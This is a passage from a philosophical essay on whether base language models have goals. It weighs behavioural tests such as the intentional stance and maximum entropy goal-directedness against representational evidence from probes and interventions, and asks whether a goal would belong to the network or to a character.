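| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 |

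A simple reaction explains the wall-follower's movement better than a desire to avoid walls does. The slow route to the balloon still counts as an agent's, because it would have been hard to reach that balloon by simple reactions. The method has no option for "neither", so it gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device's, even though neither the agent family nor the device family predicted it well.

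The last two rows matter most for text predictors. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, a path that changed direction looked like a device's. Once they allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the same path became overwhelmingly likely to be an agent's. They conclude that something can switch goals and still count as an agent if the switches are rare.

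These verdicts depend on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. Their devices had almost no memory, and devices with more memory might have explained some of the direct routes. If the observer considers every possible program, some devices will contain a small planning routine that works out the best action for a goal and takes it. Describing an agent as such a device adds only the fixed length of the routine, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the computing time they need, which is close to Dennett's point that what matters is the predictive power we can feasibly get.

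### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a different formal version, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising U" predicts the decision.

That hypothesis needs to cover clumsy optimisers as well as perfect ones. So for each level of success that the system could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, and assumes nothing else about how the system behaves. For a single decision, these policies have the form

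π_β(a|s) = exp(β·E[U|a,s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U|a′,s])

where s is the situation, a is the chosen option and the sum runs over all the options a′. The number β measures rationality. At 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score comes from the β that predicts the actual behaviour best, minus the score of a uniform guess among the n options:

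MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n)]

If the seller makes the right choice nine times out of ten, and a right choice counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the best-fitting β is about 1.1, which gives the right choice a probability of 0.9. The average log probability of her decisions is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Tossing a coin would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so her MEG is about 0.37 per decision. Over ten decisions this comes to 3.7, so the goal hypothesis makes the record about 40 times as probable as coin-tossing does. A perfect seller would score 0.69 per decision, the maximum with two options.

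Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. But a seller who always makes the wrong choice scores as high as a perfect one, because she is equally predictable. The paper points out that making the score negative when performance is worse than random would fix this.

A more serious limitation for the intentional-stance criterion is that MEG compares goal-based prediction only with chance. The calculation doesn't include the rule about taking the third offer, so the seller's MEG would still be 0.37 even if that rule had predicted all ten decisions perfectly. A thermostat that always heats when it should gets the maximum score, although Orseau and colleagues would consider it about equally likely to be an agent or a device. A high MEG therefore shows that attributing a goal predicts better than guessing, which is necessary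 but not sufficient for meeting the criterion.

If the tester doesn't know the goal, the method searches a class of utility functions and keeps the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In one experiment, an agent had to reach any square in a goal region. Enlarging the region made the task easier and so lowered the score for the true goal, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimising.

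Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a general form of this difficulty against all such measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Adding one more condition to a goal produces a new goal, and the behaviour may fit both. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't an objective measure.

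Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score is always relative to a model, but the score isn't arbitrary. Two testers who agree on the goal, the alternatives and the test cases will get the same score. They can also often separate two goals with a new test. For example, they can move the deadline to find out whether the seller wants a high price or a high price by Friday. But Rajcic and Søgaard do show that this process has no natural end, so a tester can only establish that a goal scores higher than the alternatives somebody thought of.

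They raise another problem that applies to haggling. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on whether the other is bluffing, which depends on what the other expects. The calculation quickly becomes intractable. A tester can avoid this by scripting the buyer's lines, but then learns only how the seller behaves against that script.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that using MEG to score a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because any deterministic policy gets a maximal score for producing its own outputs if the class of utility functions is rich enough. The tester should choose something coarser, such as the final price, which can be the same in stories that differ in almost every word.

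### The case from newly coined names

Neither calculation used a language model. The philosophers who apply interpretationism to language models rely on more informal comparisons of one explanation with another.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a rival to the agent description that they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote without wanting or believing anything. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to the poet only because somebody originally used the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can also account for the new sentences that language models write. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama", the result is new and false but still meaningful, because its words and structure both came from people.

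Names that the model has just invented are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. That hypothesis also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

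A bibliotechnist could look for the missing intention in the people who rated the model's answers during post-training, its developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each. For example, if a random process had produced the same prompt, the name would apparently still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything. They consider the reader the most promising candidate, but then need to explain why the same words would be meaningless if wind had written them in sand.

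They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them.

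GPT-4 may also have written its description without settling on Robespierre, like the dialogue system that plays twenty questions without having picked an object. A tester could check this by regenerating the model's answer to "Who is it?" several times. If the answer was sometimes Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the same reaction, the supposed intention would predict the model's behavior badly. Even if the intention is real, it lasts for a few paragraphs and concerns the use of a name, so it is much more limited than a standing goal.

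Lederman and Mahowald conjecture, but did not test, that models without reinforcement learning from human feedback could do the task well enough for their argument. If so, the argument extends to base models. They also assumed, but did not show, that models could do a harder version of the task, in which the model draws a picture out of text characters and names its parts.

Goldstein and Levinstein require more than isolated intentions, and ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Its behaviour in games looks like the execution of a plan, which they find suggestive but not decisive. They ask about action mainly in chatbots and about representation in the underlying models, so even a clear finding that a chatbot has goals would reveal little about a base model.

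Stability depends on how much behaviour the observer groups together. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address this in a 2025 manuscript, *What does ChatGPT want?* On their account, an interpretationist should look for things whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The limit on division is needed because anything looks coherent in small enough pieces. If we treated a seller as a new person each time she lowered her price, each person would be consistent, but we would not have predicted any of the price changes.

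Goldstein and Lederman deny that a whole model meets this criterion, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any one set of beliefs and desires to predict it adequately. Their conclusion should apply even more strongly to a base model, which has had no post-training to favour one kind of character.

### Two reservations

Some philosophers accept that the intentional stance is useful for language models but resist the conclusion that the models have goals. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) thinks the stance is harmless as shorthand, as when people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park without meaning it literally. He worries that people forget it is shorthand when they talk about language models.

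Shanahan's main example is a model that answers questions by continuing a sample conversation, much as a base model can. When Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, it produces "Burundi". Shanahan allows Alice to say casually that the model knew the answer, but he denies that it has beliefs, strictly speaking, because the underlying model only supplies the words that are likely to come next. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about twinkling. A believer must also be able to tell truth from falsehood, and the model cannot check its words against the world.

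Shanahan's argument is about belief, but it affects goals too, because a desire predicts an action only together with beliefs about how to satisfy it. An interpretationist will reply that Shanahan has conceded that attributing beliefs predicts the system's behavior, and is merely asking for something more. To that extent, the dispute is about what "belief" should mean, which no experiment will settle.

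Part of Shanahan's case does concern prediction. He points out that a bare model is more likely to answer a question laid out like a play script, with the speakers' names, than one where the answer would directly follow the question. We would expect this of something that continues documents, but it makes no sense if we think of the model as someone who knows the answer and wants to help. For a base model, then, the design stance sometimes predicts better, and an interpretationist has to count that against the agent description.

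Frankish accepts Dennett's standard but still finds very little desire in language models. He asked ChatGPT 3.5, a post-trained model, about Balzac, and it said that Balzac married in Berdychiv. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that we could have predicted these replies only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, though, the model said that he married in Paris.

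The intentional stance tells us to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish thinks a language model has no needs, so we have no reason to say it wants to inform or comfort anybody. He attributes only one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player has to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his view, the model wants anything else only as a means to playing the game well.

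The argument depends heavily on the appeal to needs, which someone who cares only about prediction may not accept. Suppose ChatGPT plays the seller. If we assume it wants to play the chat game, we can expect a convincing seller, but we still need her interest in the price to predict her next line. Frankish could account for that interest with a belief instead of a desire, by saying the model believes that a good move in this game is whatever a seller who wants a high price would say. Within the story, this belief gives the same predictions as a desire for a high price. The predictions differ when the role changes, because a desire for high prices should carry over to the next role, while a belief about sellers needn't affect it.

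The chat game does not suit a base model, because the model has no particular tendency to cooperate. The natural replacement is a game of predicting the next word, which Frankish thinks would be much less useful. To predict anything specific, we would have to attribute to the model very detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we would gain nothing over the design stance.

### Which description wins for a base model

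Three possible descriptions of the base model in the house sale are that the network wants a high price, that the seller in the story wants a high price, and that the network writes likely text.

"The network wants a high price" fails when the opening features a buyer, because it predicts the wrong move at nearly every turn. The other two descriptions are harder to compare. "It writes likely text" is true of every prompt, but an observer can't predict from it alone whether the seller will accept $226,000. The observer also has to consider what usually happens in stories like this one, which is largely that skilled negotiators want high prices and act accordingly. A person using the description "it writes likely text" would therefore rely partly on the seller's goal to make the prediction.

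The description "it writes likely text" can still improve predictions based on the seller's goal. Suppose the buyer asks for three concessions in each story and the seller refuses two-thirds of all these requests. If every story has the same kind of seller, who gives in to each request with an independent probability of one-third, she will refuse all three in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the stories. But the network may instead write a firm seller who always refuses in two-thirds of the stories and a soft one who always gives in in the rest, because such openings lead to that mixture. Then the seller will refuse all three requests in about 67% of the stories. A tester could easily tell these two cases apart. In the second case, the best prediction uses likely text to predict the mixture of sellers and a goal to predict what each seller does.

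The same division appears across prompts. A base model can change goals with every new opening, so to describe the network as a single agent, we would have to say that it keeps changing its mind, as Orseau and colleagues' marker did between balloons. They made such switches improbable, so each one lowers the probability of the agent hypothesis. A device description, such as "this kind of opening produces this kind of character", avoids this reduction because it predicts the goal from the opening. If someone ran their calculation on a base model over many prompts, it would probably classify the network as a device, while the seller within one story could easily be classified as an agent. Nobody in this literature has reported doing so.

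The remaining suggestion is that the network wants to predict well. This is worth adding only if it predicts something that "it writes likely text" does not. If a tester found the network steering its stories into predictable repetition, and adapting to obstacles as it did so, that would be some evidence for the goal. Without such evidence, we should leave the goal out, following Dennett's rule of parsimony.

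Which description predicts best therefore depends on the measure. The seller's goal is the most accurate on one prompt, at an effort that a person can manage. "It writes likely text" has the widest coverage, and the two together are the most accurate over many prompts in a reasonably short description. Interpretationism as Lederman and Mahowald state it leaves the choice of measure open, because "a wide range of circumstances" could mean other offers from the same buyer, where the seller's goal predicts well, or other openings for the same network, where it fails.

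## Representational tests: what must be present inside the system

An interpretationist can decide whether the seller has a goal from her behaviour alone, as long as that includes what she would do in other circumstances. The representational criterion also depends on how the system produces the behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block made the classic argument for considering this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

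### The machine that looks up every reply

A person can type only finitely many strings of English sentences in an hour. In principle, a very large team could therefore list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Block suggests the team could keep the replies convincing by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence.

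Block's machine can converse sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his skill from them. Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. He accepts that Martians who process information very differently from us could be as intelligent as we are.

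His argument is about intelligence, but a similar machine raises the same problem for goals. If the team writes the lines of a skilled house seller instead of Aunt Bertha's, the machine will haggle well against any buyer. It will beat a random baseline, and assuming that it wants a high price will predict its replies better than any rule short enough to use. Yet nothing in the machine compares replies or the prices they would lead to, because the programmers did all of that when they wrote the list.

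*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block draws the wrong lesson, because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that predictive success makes a goal real can also accept that the machine has one. So Block's example mainly persuades people who already feel that the machine wants nothing.

A language model can't be a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many for any network to store. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment showing what a predictor can learn instead. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes on its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error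 rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well when the researchers left all games with one particular opening out of its training data.

The Othello network had no post-training, so this result bears directly on next-token predictors. The network learned to track the board, so Block's table describes it poorly. But it learned to predict legal moves, and a player can make legal moves all game without trying to win. Tracking the board therefore doesn't show that the network has a goal.

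### What a representationalist requires

According to representationalism, to desire something is to have an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an influential version by the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1987), who set three conditions on the states that a theory treats as beliefs and desires:

1. The states are semantically evaluable. A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or not.
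2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. For example, someone who wants a high price, and thinks that mentioning another bidder will help to get one, will tend to mention another bidder.

Under a representational test, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents an outcome, is available to planning, and directs the system's output towards that outcome. A network that reads a report on the housing market may well represent high prices, but that alone would meet only the first requirement.

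Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI systems meet Fodor's conditions easily. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a text file of memories and aims, and a program feeds the relevant parts to GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, to plan the resident's day. One resident, whose file included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like. The sentence about the party has a meaning, it caused the behaviour, and it combined with other sentences in the file much as common sense would predict.

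The goals of Smallville's agents are written down in readable text. The opening of a base model's story can play a similar role. If it says that the seller wants the highest price she can get, that sentence has a meaning and affects everything she says afterwards. The next sentence may say that the buyer wants to pay as little as possible, and it also has a meaning and causal powers. Whether either sentence amounts to a desire depends on Fodor's third condition, that the generalisations of commonsense psychology largely hold, and on whose behaviour has to fit them.

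Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models themselves. A network may have rich representations that don't play the role of beliefs or desires, particularly if they don't guide behaviour consistently across prompts. They still expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a network.

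Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) argues, according to its summary on PhilPeople, that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Both methods can teach a system to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output leads to. Next-token prediction counts as supervised learning because the network's guesses never affect the training text. On this account, a base model is not an agent, but an assistant trained with reinforcement learning could be one.

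Butlin's argument makes agency depend on a system's past. If two networks had identical weights but only one had acquired them through reinforcement learning, the argument would seem to make only that one an agent, even though no test of the networks could tell them apart. Someone who thinks a goal depends on how a system works now will treat its training history as evidence about what is inside, and will still want to examine the internals directly.

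Butlin has also questioned whether systems like the residents of Smallville are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he concludes that many of them are. But showing that a system is an agent doesn't show that it has desires. In earlier work, Butlin argues that basic drives, such as hunger, are not desires. If he is right, a state that merely pushes a system towards certain outputs may not be a desire either.

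### Representing a desire and having one

To predict the seller's next line, a network has to represent what she wants, or something that does the same job. Andreas gives the general reason. He models the writing of a text in three steps. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I that suits them, and produces an utterance U that carries out the intention:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D),  I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

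Training shows the network only U. However, the first part of a document, u, is evidence about its author's beliefs and desires, and these are evidence about the rest of the document, v:

p(v | u) = Σ p(v | B, D, u) · p(B, D | u)

The sum runs over the possible combinations of beliefs and desires. The last factor is an estimate of what someone believes and wants, so a network that forms such estimates can lower its prediction error. The same applies to characters in a story.

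A system can represent a desire without having it. A buyer's agent in a house sale has to work out what the seller wants, but doesn't come to want it. A network that accurately predicted text about the sale would represent both the seller's desire for a high price and the buyer's desire for a low one. If representing a desire were enough to have it, the network would want the price to be both high and low.

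*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a language model's activations can contain information about what a user wants without that information guiding the reply. Someone who shares a finished project may want recognition or an evaluation. In six models, a linear probe could tell from the activations which of these the sender wanted, yet the models often failed to act on it and criticised the code of someone who wanted recognition. These replies are typical of assistants, so the result is not direct evidence about base models.

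Andreas suggests a way to tell beliefs from desires. A belief is a part of the system's state that has high mutual information with its observations, meaning that knowing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other. A desire is a part of the state that is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the system's actions.

The activations that represent "the seller wants a high price" count as a desire or a belief depending on whether the system is the seller or the network. Within one story, they should stay much the same whether the buyer offers $220,000 or $235,000, and the seller's replies depend on them. By Andreas's test, that makes them the seller's desire. Across many stories, they appear when the opening describes such a seller and not when it describes something else. They therefore depend on what the network has read, which makes them the network's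 belief about her.

This creates a difficulty for a method that *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes. Researchers compare an internal state with three lists of functions, one each for beliefs, desires and intentions, and classify the state if it fits exactly one list. The representation of the seller's desire fits two lists, so researchers can't classify it until somebody specifies whose state it is.

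As in his toy encyclopedia example, Andreas attributes beliefs to the individual agents that a model represents in context, not to the model as a whole. He also argues that, in some contexts, language models have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a program that plans a robot's movements. This sense is modest, but a sentence in a novel does not have beliefs or goals even in this sense.

### How to tell the difference

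Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* page, beliefs function to represent accurately how things are, while desires function to make the world fit the mind. If I find no beer in the fridge, I should drop any belief that there is some, but if I want there to be some, I should go and buy it.

Suppose the network has an internal state that stands for the house selling for $240,000, and a person inserts a paragraph into the text in which a survey finds damp. If the state is a forecast, it should weaken, but if it is a goal, it should persist and the text that follows should change in ways that restore the price. This test can't distinguish a goal of the network's from an accurate forecast about a determined seller, because such a seller would probably try to restore the price too.

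Checking which outputs the state affects is more informative. The network writes the seller's lines, but also the buyer's lines, the survey and the weather. If the network itself wanted a high price, it could easily get one by writing a gullible buyer or having a second bidder arrive. If it only represents the seller's desire, strengthening that representation should make her more demanding and leave the buyer as stubborn as before. Researchers could steer the network along the relevant direction and compare the two characters. They would also need to vary the obstacles, since a direction that encoded only "expensive" would raise prices throughout the story without representing a goal.

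Another clue is whether a state works the same way when the network reads as when it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*). A model produces no text while it processes a prompt, so a state that would later drive its output may, at that stage, only describe what the model has read. During prediction training, a base model only reads. A state that helped it predict a human author's next words will help produce those words once a program starts drawing tokens from the predictions. The activations are the same in both cases, and the difference is whether a program uses the predictions to generate text.

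A goal of the network's own might take effect only when its outputs matter. An assistant could have such a goal, because special markers in its input show which turns are its own. A base model's input usually doesn't show whether a person or the network wrote the text so far.

Williams also distinguishes two senses of "function". In the weaker sense, a state has a directive function if it causes the relevant behaviour. In the stronger sense, the state must also exist because causing that behaviour was useful, as hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Prediction training rewards states for forecasting text, not for steering it, so a base model's states could have a directive function only in the weaker sense. Reinforcement learning could produce states that have one in the stronger sense. This fits Butlin's division between the two kinds of training.

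An evaluative representation encodes how favourable something is to the system in its present context. Finding one would be stronger evidence of a goal than finding a forecast, and researchers look for one in experiments with preference vectors. But Butlin's *Directive Content* (2020) warns that nobody has established what makes a representation an instruction to do something rather than a description of doing it as valuable, so finding a state that tracks value would not settle which of the two it is.

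### Planning a rhyme

Williams mainly asks whether language models have anything like intentions. An intention is more than a desire because it settles what to do. He compares two kinds of representation in language models with five features of human intentions. The table gives his examples, slightly simplified, and his assessment.

| Feature | Example in a person | In language models |
|---|---|---|
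| Directive function | Intending to put beer in the fridge makes you put it there | Some evidence, but it depends on what "function" means |
| Distance in time | You can intend to retire decades from now | Present to some degree |
| Abstraction | You can intend to get a well-paid job without having chosen one | Present to some degree |
| Commitment | Intending to meet a friend for lunch rules out leaving town that day | Weakest match |
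| Planning | Intending to go on holiday leads you to buy tickets | Fairly strong, with qualifications |

One kind of representation is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues studied in the base model GPT-J and several other networks. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then "up", a model will usually continue with "down". The researchers extracted a vector from the activations that seemed to represent the task of giving a word's opposite. When they added this vector to the activations of a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

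The vector represents a task in general terms and makes the model perform it, so it resembles an intention. But it could equally be a forecast that the document will continue with opposites, which the model then carries out one word at a time. The experiment doesn't involve an outcome that the model has to reach in several steps.

The other kind, which covers several steps, comes from a study of poetry by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave Claude, a post-trained assistant, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude could have selected each word as it came and a rhyme only at the end, or it could have selected the final word in advance and written towards it.

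The researchers broke the activations down into features, which are components that respond to or promote something recognisable. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. This feature made Claude more likely to end the second line with "rabbit", and suppressing it made that ending unlikely. It also influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". A feature for rhyming with "it" seemed to activate the "rabbit" feature and features for other words such as "habit", much as having an aim makes a person think of ways to achieve it.

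This is good evidence of a plan, in the limited sense of a representation of a later word that shapes the words leading up to it. That representation is also a forecast of the later word. A base model learning to predict human couplets would benefit from the same mechanism, since a good guess at the final word makes the earlier words easier to predict. So we should expect such plans in base models that are good enough at poetry, though Lindsey and colleagues' result comes from an assistant. The study doesn't show a standing goal, because the outcome is one word at the end of one line, and the poem's form explains why the line should rhyme.

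Williams's main reservation is about commitment. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and all of them influenced the text. Claude was biased towards one ending without ruling out the others, so another attempt might end differently. By contrast, a person who intended to have lunch with a friend and be on a plane at the same time would be making a mistake.

A predictor, however, can be right to keep several endings open. Suppose 70% of human poets would end the line with "rabbit" and 30% with "habit". A network that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61. One that commits to "rabbit", giving it 0.99 and "habit" 0.01, has an average penalty of about 1.39. Prediction training therefore discourages commitment until the text makes one ending much more likely. Once the line contains "starving", for example, "rabbit" fits much better than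 "habit". In a base model, most of the commitment probably comes from the words already in the text.

On his PhilPeople page, Iwan Williams calls his overall result mixed. Some representations in language models resemble intentions in surprising ways but differ from human intentions in important ways. He suspects that the question of whether a language model has intentions may have no clear yes-or-no answer.

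### Finding a way across a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied a model with a more obvious goal than reaching a rhyming word. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before and just after its written reasoning as it moved across a grid towards a goal square. They then trained probes to tell from these activations whether each square was a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position.

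Arghal and colleagues report on their conference poster that a linear probe identified between 20% and 39% of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A probe that was itself a small neural network identified about 70%. The maps it recovered were blurred and often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal, but its best guess for the goal's location was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even in the largest grids.

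The researchers could then check whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map recovered from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on that map. Such moves can still be aimed at the goal, just as someone who walks to the wrong house because of a bad map still wants to get to the right one. Behaviour alone can't provide this kind of evidence.

I would not put too much weight on that figure, though.

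The recovered map explained the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did: 82.5% of moves were optimal on the map, compared with about 87% in the grid. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some bad moves will look optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several likely positions of the goal and the model, the maps explained more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But this looser standard makes more moves count as optimal whether or not the model was following such a map.

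They also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't build on its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guesses. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Larger decoders weren't consistently better, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. However, random guessing is a low standard, because routes often continue in the same direction and a decoder can learn this from its training examples.

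After the reasoning, the next move was easier to recover from the activations, but the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing its next step.

The study therefore provides good evidence of a rough map, some evidence of a short plan, and more indirect evidence of a goal. The probe's results for the "goal" label show that the model represents where the goal square is, which is a belief about the grid. For a representationalist, having a goal also requires a state that makes the model head for that square. The model's behaviour suggests that it has such a state, but the probes didn't identify it.

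The model is also post-trained and was prompted to reach the square. A base model continuing a record of someone else's walk might need a similar map, just as the Othello network needed a board. The map and plan could then be part of a forecast about the walker.

### What probes can miss

A network may not use the information that a probe can extract from it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where their probes had decoded the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer's activations at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals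 little about which internal states the model uses to choose a move.

These results show why a representational test needs interventions as well as probes. They don't show that the model doesn't use its map, because it may store the same information in several places, so that changing one copy makes no difference. A large enough intervention can also push activations into a state that never occurs normally, and the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network usually works.

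Researchers can also fail to find a goal that is there. If Arghal and colleagues had used only a linear probe, they would have concluded that the model had hardly any map. A goal could be spread over many layers and tokens, or take a form that nobody had thought to label. A failed search is stronger evidence that there is no goal if the same method has already found a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a similar network.

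Some systems may pursue an outcome without representing it. For example, perhaps no state inside AlphaGo's policy network represents winning. If so, the representational criterion implies that the network doesn't have the goal of winning, no matter how well that goal predicts its moves. A representationalist can accept this result, just as an interpretationist can accept that Block's machine has a goal. If both do, better probes won't settle their disagreement.

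## Who would own the goal: the network, the conversation or the character

A tester who finds a goal in the house sale still has to say whose goal it is. Most answers start from the simulator picture, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in the essay *Simulators* (2022). On this picture, a network trained to predict text can generate a vast range of characters, or simulacra, to suit the text it receives. Beckmann and Butlin's examples are a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain and a paranoid conspiracy theorist.

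Shanahan and colleagues use the term "role play" for much the same arrangement. They want to keep using everyday words such as "knows" and "thinks" for what a dialogue system does, without crediting the network with human characteristics it lacks. They offer a simple metaphor, in which the system plays one character, and a subtler one, in which many characters remain possible and each new piece of text makes some of them less likely.

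The subtler metaphor affects who would own the goal. Suppose the opening of the house sale makes a firm seller, who refuses every concession, twice as likely as a soft one, who refuses half of them. After one refusal, the probability that the seller is firm rises from 67% to 80%, and after a second it rises to 89%. Her determination isn't yet settled early in the story, so saying that "the seller" wants the highest price she can get is partly a guess about which seller the text will turn out to contain.

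The simulator picture can seem to leave nobody to own a goal because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, it could be taken to mean that there is only a network, which is deeply unlike an agent, and many short-lived characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which builds on the role-play account, treats the matter as one of degree. It becomes more legitimate to speak literally of a conversational agent's beliefs, and to some extent its goals, if the agent can consult the world outside its text. A longer lifetime and a persistent memory might also make it more legitimate to speak of its desires and selfhood. A base model continuing a story has none of these features.

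### What an owner would need

Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. He says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", so that he can discuss what has them without first deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether they are real. Congdon may be right, but the question of ownership arises either way. Even someone who thinks the seller's desire is a useful fiction has to decide which outputs the fiction covers.

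Beckmann and Butlin list five requirements that Chalmers sets for the thing we are talking to:

1. It actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
2. It persists through the conversation.
3. Its apparent beliefs and desires are coherent.
4. The beliefs and desires that a theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have.
5. It is a single, unified system.

Chalmers meant the list for conversations, but it also applies to a story. No candidate meets all five equally well. The network produces every line the seller speaks but doesn't appear to want what she wants. The seller has coherent aims, but it is unclear in what sense she processes anything.

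### The network

The argument for attributing a goal to the network is that the same network does all the computing, whatever the prompt. A goal of its own could explain a pattern that appeared across stories with nothing else in common.

Chalmers gives three reasons for rejecting the network as the owner of the goal. Strictly speaking, a network is an abstract function, which could exist without any computer running it. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

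Neither the network's abstractness nor its constancy seems to settle whether it can own a goal. We can talk about the network as it actually runs, and a long-standing goal might well stay fixed while a conversation moves on. The variation in the network's behaviour is a much better objection, especially for a base model, which has no usual character. This variation also led Goldstein and Lederman to reject the whole model.

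Beckmann and Butlin describe one way the network could again become a good candidate for owning the goal. If post-training made every character except the helpful assistant inaccessible, each network would have one stable character, and it would hardly matter whether we called the network or the character the owner. This doesn't apply to base models, which by definition haven't had post-training.

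The network could contain a state that favours some outcome in every story, whatever the characters want, and a representationalist might call that state the network's goal. The objection from varied behaviour removes one reason to expect such a state, but doesn't rule it out.

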